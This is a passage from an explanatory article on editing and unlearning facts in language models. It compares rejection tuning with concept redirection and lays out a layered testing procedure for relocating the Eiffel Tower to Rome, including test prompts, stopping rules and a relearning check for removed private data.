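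The columns aren't perfectly comparable. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, a model that knew nothing would still give the right answer a probability of about 25%, so the largest meaningful fall from the original 71.5% would be about 65%. A fall of 5.7% is still tiny compared with that.

Rejection tuning also cut the probability of correct answers to open questions about people the models were supposed to remember, by 48.1%, so most of its apparent success was a general tendency not to answer. In multiple choice, the falls were 5.7% for the people to be forgotten and 5.3% for the others, so the forgetting was hardly selective.

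Ye and colleagues propose concept redirection, which changes whom the model takes a name to mean. Like ROME, it makes a rank-one change to an MLP at the last token of the name. For example, they redirect "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", so that questions about King retrieve facts about Trump. The method did best in every column above and lowered correct answers about the remembered people by at most 7.8%. However, its effect still depended on the form of the question, and was about three times as large for open questions as for multiple choice. It also wouldn't suit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, because redirecting "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" would also make the model treat the tower as an ancient stone arena.

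Elhelo and colleagues found separate components for the same fact in different formats, which could explain some of this. A much simpler explanation could also be that the edit has a weaker effect in some formats. In the earlier example, "Rome" scored 10 and "Paris" scored 6. If a multiple-choice prompt reduced the edit's contribution to 4 and left the original 6 unchanged, the model would answer "Paris" again, even if it stored only one copy of the fact.

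### Testing the move to Rome

The following procedure puts these results together for the tower. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Decide what should change. The city, country and local language should, but not the tower's height, its builder or the location of the Louvre. The engineer writes down the expected answers before making any edit.
2. Check the original model. A format is useful only if the model reliably answers "Paris" in it beforehand. Otherwise a later wrong answer says nothing about the edit.
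3. Locate the fact under several tasks. The engineer traces it with completion, open, multiple-choice, verification and two-step prompts, and keeps the maps separate. Multiple-choice and verification prompts often contain the word "Paris", so their controls must contain it too. Layers that appear in several maps are good candidates, but layers that appear in only one should stay on the list.
4. Add controls. The list should include the layer that usually works best in that model, plus some layers with weak effects in every map. Each edit should change the same number of weights with the same amount of optimisation.
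5. Choose the layer by edit success. The engineer edits a hundred or so other landmarks at every candidate layer, on separate copies of the model, and picks the layer with the best results across all the formats. Hase and colleagues found that the layer predicted success far better than a fact's own trace did, so the average over other landmarks is probably the better guide. Using other landmarks also keeps the tower's test questions out of the choice.
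6. Make the edit on the tower and run the tests below, with wordings that played no part in the earlier steps.

| Test | Example | Expected answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome |
| Multiple choice | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? Paris, Rome, Madrid or Vienna? | Rome |
| Verification | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | False |
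| Two steps, tower named | What is the main language of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower? | Italian |
| Two steps, tower described | Which city contains the tower that Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair? | Rome |
| Counterfactual | Suppose the Eiffel Tower stood in Berlin. What language would the signs around it be in? | German |
| Same subject, other fact | What is the Eiffel Tower mostly made of? | Iron |
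| Neighbour | Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris |
| Unrelated fact | What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo |

The counterfactual question uses Berlin rather than Rome because the model could copy "Rome" from the premise whether or not the edit had worked. Each multiple-choice question needs a version with the right answer in each position, as in the experiments by Elhelo and colleagues, in case the model favours one position. The verification test needs both the true statement about Rome and the false one about Paris, because a model that always answers "false" would pass if only the false statement were used.

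The engineer should run every test twice, once with an immediate answer and once with written reasoning, and read the reasoning as well as the answer. Reasoning can bring back a fact that a direct answer no longer shows. If the model writes that the tower is in Paris and then picks "Rome", the old fact is still available.

The clearest reason to stop is that the edited model still answers "Paris" more often than a preset limit in at least one format where the original model could answer reliably. The engineer should apply the limit to each format separately. An edit that succeeds in 98% of completions, 96% of open questions and 20% of multiple-choice questions averages 71%, which hides a failure that any user could find by asking the question as multiple choice. A few questions per format aren't enough, because even if all 20 wordings in a format succeed, the true failure rate could still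 be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), even if the wordings are independent.

The engineer should also stop the edit if the edited model places the Louvre in Rome, if unrelated answers get worse by more than the agreed limit, or if the model still answers "Italian" when the premise puts the tower in Berlin. If editing a control layer works as well as editing the traced one, the engineer can still go ahead with the edit, but has no grounds for saying that the model stores the fact in the traced layer.

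An edit meant to remove private information needs one more test, because a model can stop giving the information while still storing it. The engineer retrains a copy of the edited model on similar information about other people, then asks the copy for the removed details many times. If it produces them, the edit only hid them, and the edited model isn't ready to release.
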